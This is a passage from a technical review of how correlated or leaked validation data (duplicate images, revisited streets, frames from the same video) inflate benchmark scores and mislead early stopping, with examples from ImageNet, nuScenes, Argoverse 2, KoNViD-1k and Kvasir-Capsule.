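Comparing checkpoints on the same frames cancels some of this noise, but the model's predictions may change for most of a clip at once, making the score jump between checkpoints. Early stopping may then select a checkpoint that scored well on a few clips by chance.

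Removing the bias can make the validation score noisier. If the engineer splits single frames at random, the validation frames come from many clips, so the score is steady but too high. Holding out 20 whole clips gives an unbiased score for new clips of the same kind, but that score varies more. The biased score may therefore look more reliable. To get a score that is both unbiased and steady, the engineer has to hold out more clips, not just more frames per clip.

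### When cross-validation is biased

In *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020) worked out more exactly when correlation biases cross-validation's estimate of a model's error. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out. It repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the errors.

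Rabinowicz and Rosset proved that cross-validation is unbiased if the left-out examples are related to the remaining data in the same way as future examples will be related to the training data, meaning that the two pairs have the same joint probability distribution. Correlation alone doesn't violate this condition. For example, a shop that wants to predict what its existing customers will spend next can fairly test a model on some of their purchases after training it on others. The same test would be too easy if the shop wanted to predict what new customers will spend. Rabinowicz and Rosset therefore reject the common view that cross-validation is always unsuitable for correlated data, which also comes up in the dispute over blocked validation for maps.

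If the condition fails, the bias *w* is the expected error on future examples minus the expected cross-validation error. Rabinowicz and Rosset derived a formula for it that applies to squared error and to models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training answers. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$w=2\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,\,y_i)-\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{new}},\,y_{\text{new}})\right]$$

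Here $y_i$ is the true answer for example *i*, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction of a model trained without that example, and "new" marks a future example. The covariance, Cov, measures how much predictions and answers vary together when the inputs are fixed. Cross-validation therefore understates the error by twice the difference between the covariance in the test and the covariance on future examples.

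The factor of two comes from expanding the squared error into $\hat y^2-2\hat y y+y^2$. The formula assumes that predictions vary as much in testing as in use, and that true answers do too. The averages of the squared terms then cancel, leaving only the difference in the middle term.

For example, suppose each purchase amount is a fixed average plus the customer's habit and a chance element, each with a variance of 1. A crude model predicts a purchase by copying another purchase from its training data. If both purchases are by the same customer, the habit cancels out and the average squared error is 2, from the two chance elements. For a new customer, the model has to copy someone else's purchase, so the two customers' habits add another 2 and the error is 4. The covariance between prediction and answer is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the formula gives a bias of 2 × (1 − 0)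 = 2, which matches the difference between the two errors.

Rabinowicz and Rosset also tested their theory on real sales data, which record 737,577 Black Friday purchases by 5,891 customers at a store. They repeatedly drew 100 customers to train models that predict how much a new customer will spend, and tested them on 900 others. The simplest of the three models used only the product category. The others added details about the customer, such as age and gender, and the largest also included occupation and city type. The simplest model had the lowest error on new customers, but ordinary cross-validation favoured a larger one. With only 100 customers, the added details probably helped the model identify individual customers, which was useful in cross-validation but not for new customers. Adding an estimate of *w* to the cross-validation error led the researchers to select the simplest model.

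The correction removes bias, but a single corrected estimate can still be far off. In a simulation with 400 observations in eight groups, the corrected estimate averaged 60.1, compared with a true error of 60.0, but its standard deviation was 12 to 13.

A model that ignores the groups doesn't solve the problem either. Even without a separate term for each customer, the habits of the customers in the sample affect the model's other coefficients, so cross-validation still underestimates its error on new customers.

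### Extension to classifiers and deep networks

In *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, Yuval and Rosset (2025) showed that the condition for unbiasedness holds for any measure of error and any model, including deep networks. They also extended the bias formula to several common losses. For a classifier with classes 0 and 1, the bias in the error rate has the same form as above, including the factor of two.

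They don't discuss attacks, but their algebra should also work for robust error with two classes. The formula would replace the prediction with a variable that is +1 if the model answers "1" under every allowed attack, −1 if it answers "0" under every allowed attack, and 0 if an attack can change the answer. The factor of two would disappear because this variable already ranges from −1 to +1.

The formula assumes that the inputs left out are no closer to the training inputs than future inputs will be. This is reasonable when examples share a hidden influence, such as a customer's habits, but not when images are near copies, because their inputs are also nearly identical. The general condition still shows that near copies cause bias if future images will have no near copies in the training data. The mixture formula estimates the size of that bias more directly, but more roughly.

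Yuval and Rosset estimate the bias by simulation. They fit a model to the data, use it to generate new sets of labels with the same correlations, retrain on each set and measure the covariance between predictions and labels. Retraining a deep network that many times would take too long, so they propose two shortcuts. One starts each retraining from the trained weights, and the other approximates retraining the last layer alone. They expect both shortcuts to underestimate the bias, since the network can't fully adapt to the new labels.

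They tested the last-layer method on photographs of celebrities, with a network that detects smiles. Each training set contained about 2,000 photographs of 100 people, and the test set contained photographs of 900 other people. Across 200 training samples, ordinary cross-validation overstated the network's accuracy, and the correction removed most of the bias. The other shortcut also reduced the bias for a network that predicted whether Airbnb properties in New York had hot water. It worked better for the error rate than for cross-entropy, which sometimes became very large on new city blocks.

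Correlation can reverse the ranking of models as well as inflate their scores. In another simulation, Yuval and Rosset compared three models that used 2, 7 and 10 input variables. Ordinary cross-validation reversed their true order by cross-entropy, while the corrected estimate ranked them correctly. Early stopping also depends on ranking, because it chooses among checkpoints.

For adversarial training, the correction would take a lot of compute because every retraining would need new attacks. If the engineer knows which images belong together, holding out whole groups is usually simpler.

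### A mapping benchmark with 93% overlap

Researchers use the satellite images in the AICrowd Mapping Challenge dataset to train networks to outline buildings. In *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023) searched the dataset for copies using a perceptual hash, a short code that describes an image's broad pattern of light and dark. Identical images always have the same code. In a trial with 5,000 planted copies, the method missed two and produced no false positives.

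In the official split, 56,368 of the 60,317 validation images and 56,608 of the 60,697 test images were also in the training set, or 93% of each. A simpler hashing method gave almost the same counts. Two other collections of aerial and satellite images had very little overlap, and the matches that Adimoolam and colleagues inspected in them were false alarms, such as patches of open water and blank images.

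The validation set also contained many copies of its own images. When Adimoolam and colleagues counted rotated and mirrored versions as the same image, only 14,166 distinct images remained. The validation set was therefore biased and much less informative than its size suggested.

To measure the effect on scores, they tested HiSup, a published network for drawing building outlines, separately on test images with and without exact copies in the training set. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the predicted outlines match the true ones. HiSup scored 79.7 on the images with copies, 65.4 on the others and 79.4 on the whole test set. With *q* = 0.933, the mixture formula predicts an overall score of

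$$0.067\times 65.4+0.933\times 79.7=78.7$$

The prediction is slightly too low, which is unsurprising because average precision is not a simple average over images. HiSup's overall score is 14 points higher than its score on images it had not seen.

Some of that gap could arise because the images without copies are harder. Retraining HiSup on a cleaned training set would settle this, but Adimoolam and colleagues did not. They found strong evidence of memorisation in images with incorrect outlines. HiSup and another network, PolyWorld, reproduced some of the annotators' mistakes on validation images, which would be unlikely if the networks relied only on what the images show.

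With this much overlap, the validation curve is nearly the same as the training curve. If *q* were 93% in the CIFAR-10 illustration, the validation score would rise from 59.8% to 87.1% while held-out robust accuracy fell by eight percentage points.

### ImageNet copies with different labels

Leaked images can also lower a score. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) found exact copies of 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in its training set, and every copy had a different label from the validation image. The creators of ImageNet had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. Many of the copies showed animals that are hard to tell apart, such as similar dog breeds, or scenes that fit more than one class.

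A network that memorises such a copy learns an answer that is counted as wrong on the validation set, so removing the copies should raise accuracy. Vasudevan and colleagues removed the copies from the training set and retrained two networks, a standard ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with three billion weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | All validation images, before | All validation images, after | Leaked images, before | Leaked images, after |
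|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 26.9 | 40.2 |
| Vision transformer | 89.5 | 89.4 | 42.5 | 45.1 |

Accuracy rose on the leaked images, as expected, but not on the validation set as a whole. Vasudevan and colleagues call this unintuitive, but the leaked images make up only 1.6% of the set. ResNet-50's gain of 13.3 points on them adds about 0.2 points to its overall accuracy, and the transformer's smaller gain adds about 0.04. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide changes of this size.

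The mixture formula must therefore account for labels, because *T* represents accuracy on the near copies only if they have the same labels in both sets. In ImageNet, accuracy was far lower on the copies than on the other images, so the leak slightly lowered the score.

Vasudevan and colleagues also often found near copies, such as photographs from the same photo shoot or cropped versions of a validation image. They note that other researchers had found near copies in CIFAR too, so some of Rice and colleagues' held-out validation images may have had near copies in the training set. Robust overfitting was still clearly visible, as the mixture formula predicts if the share of near copies was well below 21%.

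Other common image collections also seem to be below that level. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, compared 20 parts of seven collections to find evaluation images that also appear in training data. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of an evaluation set and near-identical ones up to 7%, for a total of up to 10%. These figures are probably too low, because Ramos and colleagues set a strict threshold to avoid false matches. In a trial with deliberately altered copies, some heavily altered, that threshold caught only 16% of the copies.

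A leak of 10% would inflate the scores in the CIFAR-10 illustration, but most of the fall in scores would still be visible. Random splits of video or street photographs are more likely to hide the fall, because the training and validation sets can both contain many similar images from a single recording or street.

### What an experiment would need to measure

The claim that correlated validation data hide robust overfitting is inferred from two separate bodies of evidence. Rice and colleagues showed that robust accuracy falls on independent images late in adversarial training. The studies of AICrowd and ImageNet show that copies can distort validation scores, but neither used adversarial training. For exact copies with the same labels, the conclusion follows by arithmetic from *q*, *H* and *T*. For near copies, it also depends on how much of the robustness a network memorises for one image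 carries over to a similar one.

Researchers could measure this effect with videos. They would train a network with PGD on some of the frames, save a checkpoint after every epoch, and measure each checkpoint's robust accuracy on two validation sets, one with neighbouring frames from the training recordings and one with frames from new recordings. If robust accuracy kept rising on the neighbouring frames after it had started to fall on the new recordings, the correlated set would be hiding robust overfitting. The size of the rise would show how closely near copies behave like training images, and therefore how many of them it takes to mislead early stopping.

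## Driving datasets that revisit the same streets

A self-driving car can look up lane lines and road edges in a stored map, or estimate them from its cameras and other sensors as it drives. The second approach, called online mapping, is meant for places where no stored map exists or the map is out of date, so a useful accuracy score has to come from streets the model has not seen.

Lilja, Fu and colleagues showed in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2024) that most published scores did not meet this condition. They examined nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the two public datasets most used for online mapping. Their study does not involve adversarial training, but it shows how a split that keeps whole recordings together can still leak information, and how large the resulting error can be.

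### Why the original splits suited object detection

nuScenes contains 1,000 drives of about 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore. Argoverse 2 has 1,000 drives of about 15 seconds each in six American cities. The creators of both datasets put each drive entirely in the training, validation or test set, which is a blocked split with the drive as the block.

The datasets were designed mainly for detecting other road users and forecasting their movements. A van that the car follows for 20 seconds appears in up to 40 nuScenes frames, and the split keeps all of them in the same set. If another drive passes the same corner a week later, the van will probably be gone.

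However, nuScenes covers only about 5 km² and Argoverse 2 about 17 km², so different drives often pass the same places. The table gives the percentage of frames recorded within 5 m of a training frame. Lilja and colleagues proposed the "near" split as a replacement.

| Data set | Split | Validation frames | Test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Original | 79.4 | 85.5 |
| nuScenes | Near | 0.9 | 1.1 |
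| Argoverse 2 | Original | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| Argoverse 2 | Near | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the original splits, a model can recognise a building or traffic sign and reproduce the lane lines it learned there. This amounts to locating the car in a memorised map, which is not what online mapping is supposed to test.

*MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a geographic split for mapping but keeps the original nuScenes split for object detection, because geographic overlap matters less for objects that move between visits.

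### New streets and new cities

For the near split, Lilja and colleagues drew regions on the city maps by hand and assigned each frame to a set according to its location. About 70% of the frames went to training, 15% to validation and 15% to test. Every set contains parts of every city, with a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. In nuScenes, the sets also have similar weather and times of day.

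Some nuScenes drives crossed the border between two regions, so Lilja and colleagues cut them there. Frames on either side of a cut still show some of the same road, because the models predict about 30 m ahead and behind. But this overlap is negligible, since the MapTRv2 model's test score only fell from 26.2 to 25.8 when they ignored all evaluation frames within 60 m of a training frame.

The far split is meant to test models in new cities. On Argoverse 2, Lilja and colleagues held out Miami, then Pittsburgh, then the other four cities together, and averaged the three scores. On nuScenes, they averaged two rounds, each of which trained on Boston and part of Singapore and held out the rest of Singapore. The nuScenes split therefore tests models in new districts of a city that is already in the training set.

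### How far the scores fell

An online mapping model draws lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lines or outlines. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high if the model finds most of the true lines and draws few false ones. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a limit. mAP averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m and for the three kinds of line.

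Lilja and colleagues trained and tested each model separately on each split. The table gives mAP for camera-only models. The first two scores come from test sets, and the far score is the average over the held-out areas.

| Data set | Method | Original split | Near split | Drop | Far split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | VectorMapNet | 54.8 | 18.2 | 36.6 | 8.7 |
| nuScenes | MapTR | 59.9 | 19.7 | 40.2 | 14.9 |
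| nuScenes | MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 46.5 | 21.4 |
| nuScenes | StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 46.5 | 21.3 |
| Argoverse 2 | VectorMapNet | 42.0 | 32.9 | 9.1 | 24.0 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTR | 62.1 | 48.2 | 13.9 | 41.8 |
| Argoverse 2 | MapTRv2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 10.1 | 45.5 |
| Argoverse 2 | StreamMapNet | 60.8 | 52.6 | 8.2 | 46.6 |

Two of the nuScenes models lost more than 45 points between the original and near splits. MapTRv2 fell from 65.8 to 20.1 even when it used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, as well as cameras.

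The original splits gave the wrong impression of which dataset was harder. MapTRv2 scored seven points higher on nuScenes than on Argoverse 2 with the original splits, but 29 points lower with the near splits. Argoverse 2 had less overlap in its original split, and its training set covers more streets in more cities.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of leakage, because the near split also changes which streets are in the test set. Lilja and colleagues got more direct evidence by training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives, with about the same number of weight updates. The added frames fall between the ones researchers normally use from nuScenes. The model's validation score rose from 61.5 to 86.4 on the original split, but only from 26.7 to 27.2 on the near split. The added frames gave many validation frames in the original split an even closer match in the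 training data, but barely improved the model's performance on new streets.

Frames from other streets raised the test score far more. When Lilja and colleagues added the near split's validation frames, about 6,000 in total, to the training set, the score rose by 2.5 points. Adding roughly 84,000 frames from streets already in the training set had raised it by only 0.7.

Some individual predictions also suggest memorisation. MapTR uses only the images from a single moment, yet after training on the original split it drew a branch to a parallel road that was not visible in any of them, and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. After training on the near split, it missed both. Such predictions do not always prove memorisation, since a model can sometimes infer a hidden line from the width of the road, as Lilja and colleagues acknowledge for an Argoverse 2 example.

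### Familiar places and familiar road layouts

A new street can be difficult for a mapping model because its surroundings are unfamiliar or because the road has an unusual shape. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, tried to separate these effects. For each validation scene, they measured the distance to the nearest training scene and how closely the road layout matched the most similar one in the training set.

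The two measures are strongly correlated (0.72), because scenes from the same junction share its layout. Hubbertz and colleagues therefore compared scenes within 5 m of a training scene with more distant scenes whose layouts were about equally familiar. They measured error as the median distance between predicted and true lines, accounting for the order of the points along each line.

On the original nuScenes split, error was 25% higher in the distant scenes for MapTRv2, and 24%, 33% and 57% higher for three other models. This increase comes from unfamiliar places rather than unfamiliar layouts. Among the distant scenes, error also increased as layouts became less familiar, for every model and split tested.

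MapTRv2's median error more than doubled, from 1.9 m on the original split to 4.1 m on the near split. The 25% increase from unfamiliar places alone seems to explain only part of this. Much of the rest probably comes from less familiar layouts, but the comparison is rough because the two increases were measured with differently trained models and on different sets of scenes.

The score also depends on which new streets are in the test set. Hubbertz and colleagues built another Argoverse 2 split that made the training and validation layouts as different as possible. MapTRv2 scored 34.1 mAP on it, compared with 49.5 on the near split, even though about 5% of the validation frames were within 5 m of a training frame. An engineer who knows where the cars will drive should choose test streets with layouts similar to the ones there.

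Hubbertz and colleagues also found that training sets contain many scenes with almost identical layouts. Removing most of these near-duplicates slightly improved accuracy on most splits, while removing the same number of scenes at random never improved it.

### Design choices that leakage distorted

Leakage can also mislead researchers about which parts of a model are worth keeping. For example, MapTRv2 learns three extra tasks during training. In depth supervision, it learns to estimate how far away each part of the image is. In the two segmentation tasks, it labels road markings in the camera images and in a view from above. Lilja and colleagues trained versions with and without these tasks and compared their validation mAP with MapTRv2's published scores on the original split.

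| Extra tasks | nuScenes, original split | nuScenes, near split | Argoverse 2, near split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 25.3 | 48.8 |
| Depth | 59.8 | 25.9 | 48.8 |
| Both segmentation tasks | 59.2 | 25.5 | 51.5 |
| All three | 61.5 | 26.7 | 53.1 |

The original split made the benefit of depth supervision look larger and more dependable than it was. Depth supervision alone added 3.2 points on the original split, but only 0.6 on the near split of nuScenes and nothing on Argoverse 2. Adding it to the two segmentation tasks did help, by 1.2 points on the near split and 1.6 on Argoverse 2.

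The second example is lifting, the step that converts features from the camera images into a view from above. MapTR's creators chose a lifting method called GKT after comparing several on nuScenes. In Lilja and colleagues' runs, GKT scored 48.8 to BEVFormer's 47.8 on the original split, but 19.0 to BEVFormer's 20.6 on the near split. A third method, LSS, scored slightly higher than both on each split. On Argoverse 2, LSS had the highest score on the original split and the lowest on the near split, but the three methods were within a point of one another on both. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the results give little reason to prefer GKT but don't show that it is worse.

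Leakage does not seem to have led researchers to train for the wrong length of time. Lilja and colleagues tried other learning rates, weight penalties and numbers of epochs for MapTRv2 on the near splits, and found that the original settings worked about as well. But these were ordinary training runs, so the result may not apply to adversarial training.

Lilja and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed largely the same on the near split. Zheng and colleagues later retrained more methods on it and found larger changes. The next table gives validation mAP. *DAMap* (2025) reported nuScenes results for its method, also called DAMap, on the standard split.

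| Method | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, near | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 26.7 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| DAMap | 62.8 | 25.5 | 69.4 | 49.7 |
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 27.5 | 76.9 | 52.7 |
| MapLightning | 77.7 | 35.3 | 78.0 | 63.3 |

On the original nuScenes split, MapTracker led MapTRv2 by almost 15 points. On the near split, its lead was less than one point, and on Argoverse 2 it disappeared. DAMap was slightly ahead of MapTRv2 on both original splits but behind it on both near splits.

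Leakage can also hide an improvement. MapLightning, which Zheng and colleagues designed, led MapTracker by only 1.6 points on the original nuScenes split but by 7.8 on the near split. Part of the larger lead may arise because Zheng and colleagues retrained the competing models with public code, whose settings may not suit the new split. At least some of MapTracker's advantage is real, since it beat StreamMapNet by 40.3 to 33.9 on a different geographic split of nuScenes.

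### Later use of geographic splits

That other split, proposed earlier in StreamMapNet, also separates training and validation streets but has no separate test area. *SDTagNet* (2025) and MapLightning use the near split, while *Mapping like a Skeptic* (2025) and *D2HDMap* (2026) use StreamMapNet's. *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction* (2025) tests models on new streets and also on the far split.

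Other papers report results on both an original and a geographic split. *MambaMap* (2025) reports 67.3 on the original nuScenes split, while two earlier methods in its comparison score about 37 and 38 on StreamMapNet's geographic split. *ReSMap* (2026), which adds satellite images to the model's inputs, reports 84.9 on the original split and warns that the overlap may inflate such scores. Its model also outperformed the methods it was compared with on a geographic split.

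The choice of geographic split also affects the score. Hubbertz and colleagues measured 25.0 mAP for MapTRv2 on the near split of nuScenes and 28.5 on StreamMapNet's split, a difference they attribute to more varied road layouts in StreamMapNet's training set. Scores from different splits therefore can't be compared directly, even if neither split has much overlap.

Extra inputs can make leakage worse. SDTagNet adds an ordinary navigation map to the camera images the model receives. *SDTagNet* reports that such maps increase overfitting to known places when training and evaluation areas overlap. This is plausible because the street pattern can help a model recognise where it is.

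### Adversarial training on off-road images

Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, used adversarial training on driving images. Their networks divide an image into regions such as path, grass and trees, which a truck can use to choose traction settings. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect score is 1.

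The study combined two collections of off-road photographs, with 366 and 1,076 images, and split them into 794 for training, 360 for validation and 288 for testing. Two networks, U-Net and LinkNet, were trained with PGD for 100 epochs. The table gives their scores at the end of adversarial training.

| Network | Training attack | Training IoU | Validation IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | ℓ2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
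| U-Net | ℓ∞ | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LinkNet | ℓ2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| LinkNet | ℓ∞ | 0.45 | 0.46 |

Training and validation scores are almost identical, so there is no sign of robust overfitting. With the ℓ∞ attack, the scores probably match because the networks never fitted the training images closely. But they could also match because the validation images closely resembled the training images. Deoli and colleagues give the size of each set but don't say how they assigned images to it, so neither explanation can be ruled out. They also give the attack limit as 10 without a unit, so the threat model is unclear.

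Deoli and colleagues' warning about misleading results concerns a later experiment, in which they used the adversarially trained networks to create new versions of the training images, intended to contain only features that remain useful under attack. They then trained new networks on these images without an attack and validated them on the original photographs. The IoU was 0.68 to 0.72 in training and 0.57 to 0.60 in validation. They considered these numbers promising, but the predicted regions looked poor on inspection.

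The reported problem is that the score doesn't match the visible quality of the predictions, and there is no evidence that correlated data caused this. The validation IoU was at least 0.1 below the training IoU, whereas leakage tends to bring the two together. The validation loss was already a sign of a problem, since it was above 2, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after ordinary training on the original images.

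If photographs of the same stretch of trail ended up in both the training and validation sets, the correlation between them could still have raised the scores in either experiment. Repeating the training with whole trails held out would show whether the validation scores depend on places that also appear in the training set.

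## Video frames from the same recording in both sets

nuScenes and Argoverse 2 kept every drive in a single set, so their leak came from separate drives along the same street. A random split of single video frames causes a more direct leak, because it puts nearly identical frames in both the training and validation sets.

Two studies examined this problem, one in models that rate video quality and the other in models that classify images from inside the gut. Neither used adversarial training, so neither measured robust accuracy, but both used validation frames to decide when to stop training.

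### A validation curve that never turned

Engineers who compress video want to predict how good the result will look to viewers. KoNViD-1k, a common dataset for training models that do this, contains 1,200 videos, each with an average viewer rating from 1 to 5. The usual measure of their accuracy is the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

In 2019, Varga published a method called CNN-SVR, and Varga and Szirányi published a similar one called CNN-LSTM. Both reported a rank correlation of 0.85, when the previous best was 0.78. Götz-Hahn, Hosu and Saupe (2020), in *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features*, rebuilt both methods and found that their true scores were 0.67 and 0.63.

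Both methods have two stages. The first stage further trains an object-recognition network to sort single frames into five quality classes. The second stage trains another model to predict a video's rating from that network's internal features.

The first leak was in the first stage of an early version of Varga's public code. The code set aside 240 test videos, pooled a fifth of the frames from the other 960, and divided these frames at random between training and validation. A 240-frame video supplied about 48 frames, so almost every validation frame had close neighbours with the same label in the training set. In the mixture formula, *q* was close to 100%.

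In the published learning curves, validation accuracy rose with training accuracy to more than 95% and never clearly levelled off, so training ran to its maximum length. A score that high should have raised suspicion, because videos rated 3.39 and 3.41 belong to different classes and few viewers could tell them apart. When Götz-Hahn and colleagues kept all frames from each video in the same set, accuracy on test videos peaked at 46.5% on average, compared with 41.1% for always choosing the most common class.

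When the validation frames came from separate videos, the validation loss stopped improving while the training loss was still falling, and training ended at iteration 300. Having frames from the same recording in both sets had hidden this sign of overfitting.

Infrequent validation checks would have caused trouble even without the leak. In the leaky run, the first check came after 500 iterations, well past the point where the corrected run stopped. The network trains on dozens of similar frames from each video in one epoch, so checking once per epoch is not often enough. Götz-Hahn and colleagues checked every 1,600 frames instead of roughly every 32,000.

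### Two leaks that reinforced each other

The second stage apparently used a new split of all 1,200 videos. If so, about 80% of the videos in each new test set had already been used to train or validate the network in the first stage. Götz-Hahn and colleagues inferred this second leak from the published description, and they could reproduce the published scores only by including it. The table gives rank correlations with each combination of leaks.

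| First-stage validation frames | Final test videos | CNN-SVR | CNN-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | As published | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| From the training videos | Mostly used in first stage | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| From separate videos | Mostly used in first stage | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| From the training videos | New | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| From separate videos | New | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Neither leak alone explains the published scores. For CNN-SVR, reusing videos in the test set added only 0.02 to the score when the first stage had separate validation videos, but 0.12 when it did not. This is probably because training with separate validation videos stopped before the network had memorised its training videos, so reusing them in the test helped little. With mixed validation frames, training continued until the network had memorised those videos, so reusing them raised the score more.

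An experiment with DeepBIQ, an earlier method for still images, supports this explanation. Götz-Hahn and colleagues trained its first stage on every image, including the test images, until it classified all of them correctly. The final rank correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

In the fourth row of the table, CNN-SVR scored 0.73 on new videos after the leaky first stage and only 0.67 after the corrected one. Götz-Hahn and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. The leaky split may have helped by letting the network train on frames from all 960 videos, while a correct split holds some out. First-stage training also stopped based on how well the network classified frames, and the best checkpoint for that task may not provide the best features for predicting ratings. Scores varied by 0.02 to 0.04 between random splits, so chance may account for part of the difference. Independent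 validation videos did reveal the overfitting, but this experiment doesn't show that stopping at that point improved the final model.

The effect of grouping is clearer in KADID-10k, a collection of 81 photographs with 125 distorted versions of each. Another of Varga's methods had a published rank correlation of 0.97 on this collection. Götz-Hahn and colleagues reproduced that score by splitting the images at random, but got 0.81 when they kept all versions of a photograph in the same set.

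### Checkpoints chosen by frame or by recording

A capsule endoscope is a small camera that a patient swallows. It films the gut as it passes through, and a doctor later searches the video for bleeding, ulcers and other problems. In *Kvasir-Capsule, a video capsule endoscopy dataset*, Smedsrud, Thambawita and colleagues (2021) published 47,238 labelled frames from a Norwegian hospital. The frames come from only 43 recordings, and many show nearly the same view.

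Regmi and Jha (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Video Capsule Endoscopy*, trained 19 types of network, including their own DMSNet, to sort these frames into 11 classes. Each network trained for up to 100 epochs, with early stopping based on validation frames from the official training set. One version of the experiment used random single frames for validation. The other held out four whole recordings, which left 15 for training.

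The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Accuracy is less informative here because most frames show normal tissue. One network had an accuracy of 69% but an MCC of 0.15.

The next table gives MCC on test frames, averaged over three runs. The official test set shares some recordings with the training set, so the last two columns leave those recordings out.

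| Network | Full test set, validation by frame | Full test set, validation by recording | New recordings only, validation by frame | New recordings only, validation by recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMSNet | 0.442 | 0.426 | 0.456 | 0.454 |
| SwinV1 | 0.417 | 0.365 | 0.461 | 0.372 |
| DINOv3 | 0.407 | 0.307 | 0.487 | 0.378 |
| MaxViT | 0.398 | 0.452 | 0.423 | 0.456 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 0.397 | 0.426 | 0.404 | 0.434 |
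| Average of all 19 | 0.361 | 0.347 | 0.388 | 0.367 |

On the full test set, DMSNet ranked first with validation by frame, and MaxViT ranked first with validation by recording. SwinV1 dropped from second place to eleventh and DINOv3 from third to fourteenth. The other networks moved less, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is about 0.73. With validation by recording, MaxViT led DMSNet by 0.026, which is less than the variation of about 0.05 in DMSNet's score between runs.

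On new recordings, the networks did slightly better on average with random validation frames than with four separate validation recordings, and 13 of the 19 networks scored higher. They should have done worse if random frames had led to badly timed stopping. But the stopping point wasn't the only difference, because with random frames the networks could learn from all 19 recordings in the official training set instead of 15. With only four validation recordings, early stopping may also have picked a checkpoint partly by luck.

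DINOv3's performance dropped the most, although Regmi and Jha trained only its final layer. A network with so few adjustable weights can't memorise much, so the missing recordings or an unlucky stopping point seem more likely causes than overfitting.

Regmi and Jha show that the choice of validation frames can change which network looks best. They report test scores but no validation scores, so their results don't show how much random frames overstated accuracy or delayed stopping.

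### Seven recordings in both official sets

Smedsrud and colleagues stated that no video appears in more than one part of their official split. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (Hanson and Jha, 2026) also describes the split as "video-isolated". But when Regmi and Jha compared the recording identifiers in the file names, they found seven recordings in both the training set and the test set. Frames from these recordings make up about 22% of the test set. Jha is an author of all three papers, and none of them explains the contradiction. The dataset includes a file that lists the source video of every labelled frame, so other researchers can check for the overlap.

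Regmi and Jha removed the shared recordings from the test set, which left about 18,000 frames. With validation by frame, DMSNet's MCC rose from 0.442 to 0.456, and the other 18 networks also scored higher. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated them.

Removing recordings also changed the mix of classes. A network that classified almost every frame as normal had an accuracy of 68.6% on the full test set and 72.7% on the smaller one, which suggests the smaller set contains a larger share of normal frames. Macro F1 is less sensitive to that share because it scores each class separately and gives all classes equal weight. DMSNet's macro F1 fell from 0.325 to 0.272, and 14 of the 19 networks scored lower without the shared recordings.

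The overlap may therefore have helped mainly with rare findings. But the shared recordings may instead have contained unusually clear examples of these findings. Retraining the networks without the seven recordings and testing them on the same frames as before would distinguish between these explanations.

### Findings that appear in only one recording

Splitting by recording causes a problem when a class appears in very few recordings. In the official training set, fresh blood, reddened tissue, ulcers and swollen lymph vessels each come from a single recording, and foreign bodies come from two. If an engineer holds out the only recording with an ulcer, the network has no images of ulcers to train on.

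Regmi and Jha kept all five of these classes in the training set, so their validation recordings covered only six of the 11 classes. Early stopping therefore could not detect overfitting on blood or ulcers, which are among the findings that matter most to a doctor. Validation frames chosen at random cover every class, but if a class has only one recording, its training and validation frames both come from it, and a high score may only mean that the network recognises that recording.

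Neither kind of validation can show whether the network would recognise an ulcer in a new patient. DMSNet classified 74% of the test frames with fresh blood as the pylorus, the muscular outlet of the stomach. A network trained on blood from only one recording may well have learned features of that recording rather than features of blood.

Some researchers leave out classes that are too small to divide between the two sets. *ADD-Net*, which describes a network for finding lesions, splits Kvasir-Capsule by examination and excludes a class for traces of older blood because it has too few images. This makes the remaining scores more trustworthy, but the model can't detect the excluded finding. If doctors need a model to detect a rare finding, the only remedy is to collect more recordings.

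Even a split by recording could put two examinations of the same person in different sets because, as Regmi and Jha point out, the identifiers mark recordings, not patients. If a model is meant for new patients, all of a patient's recordings should be in the same set. Smedsrud and colleagues removed the metadata to protect patients' privacy, so outside researchers can't group the recordings by patient.

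### More recordings with the same number of frames

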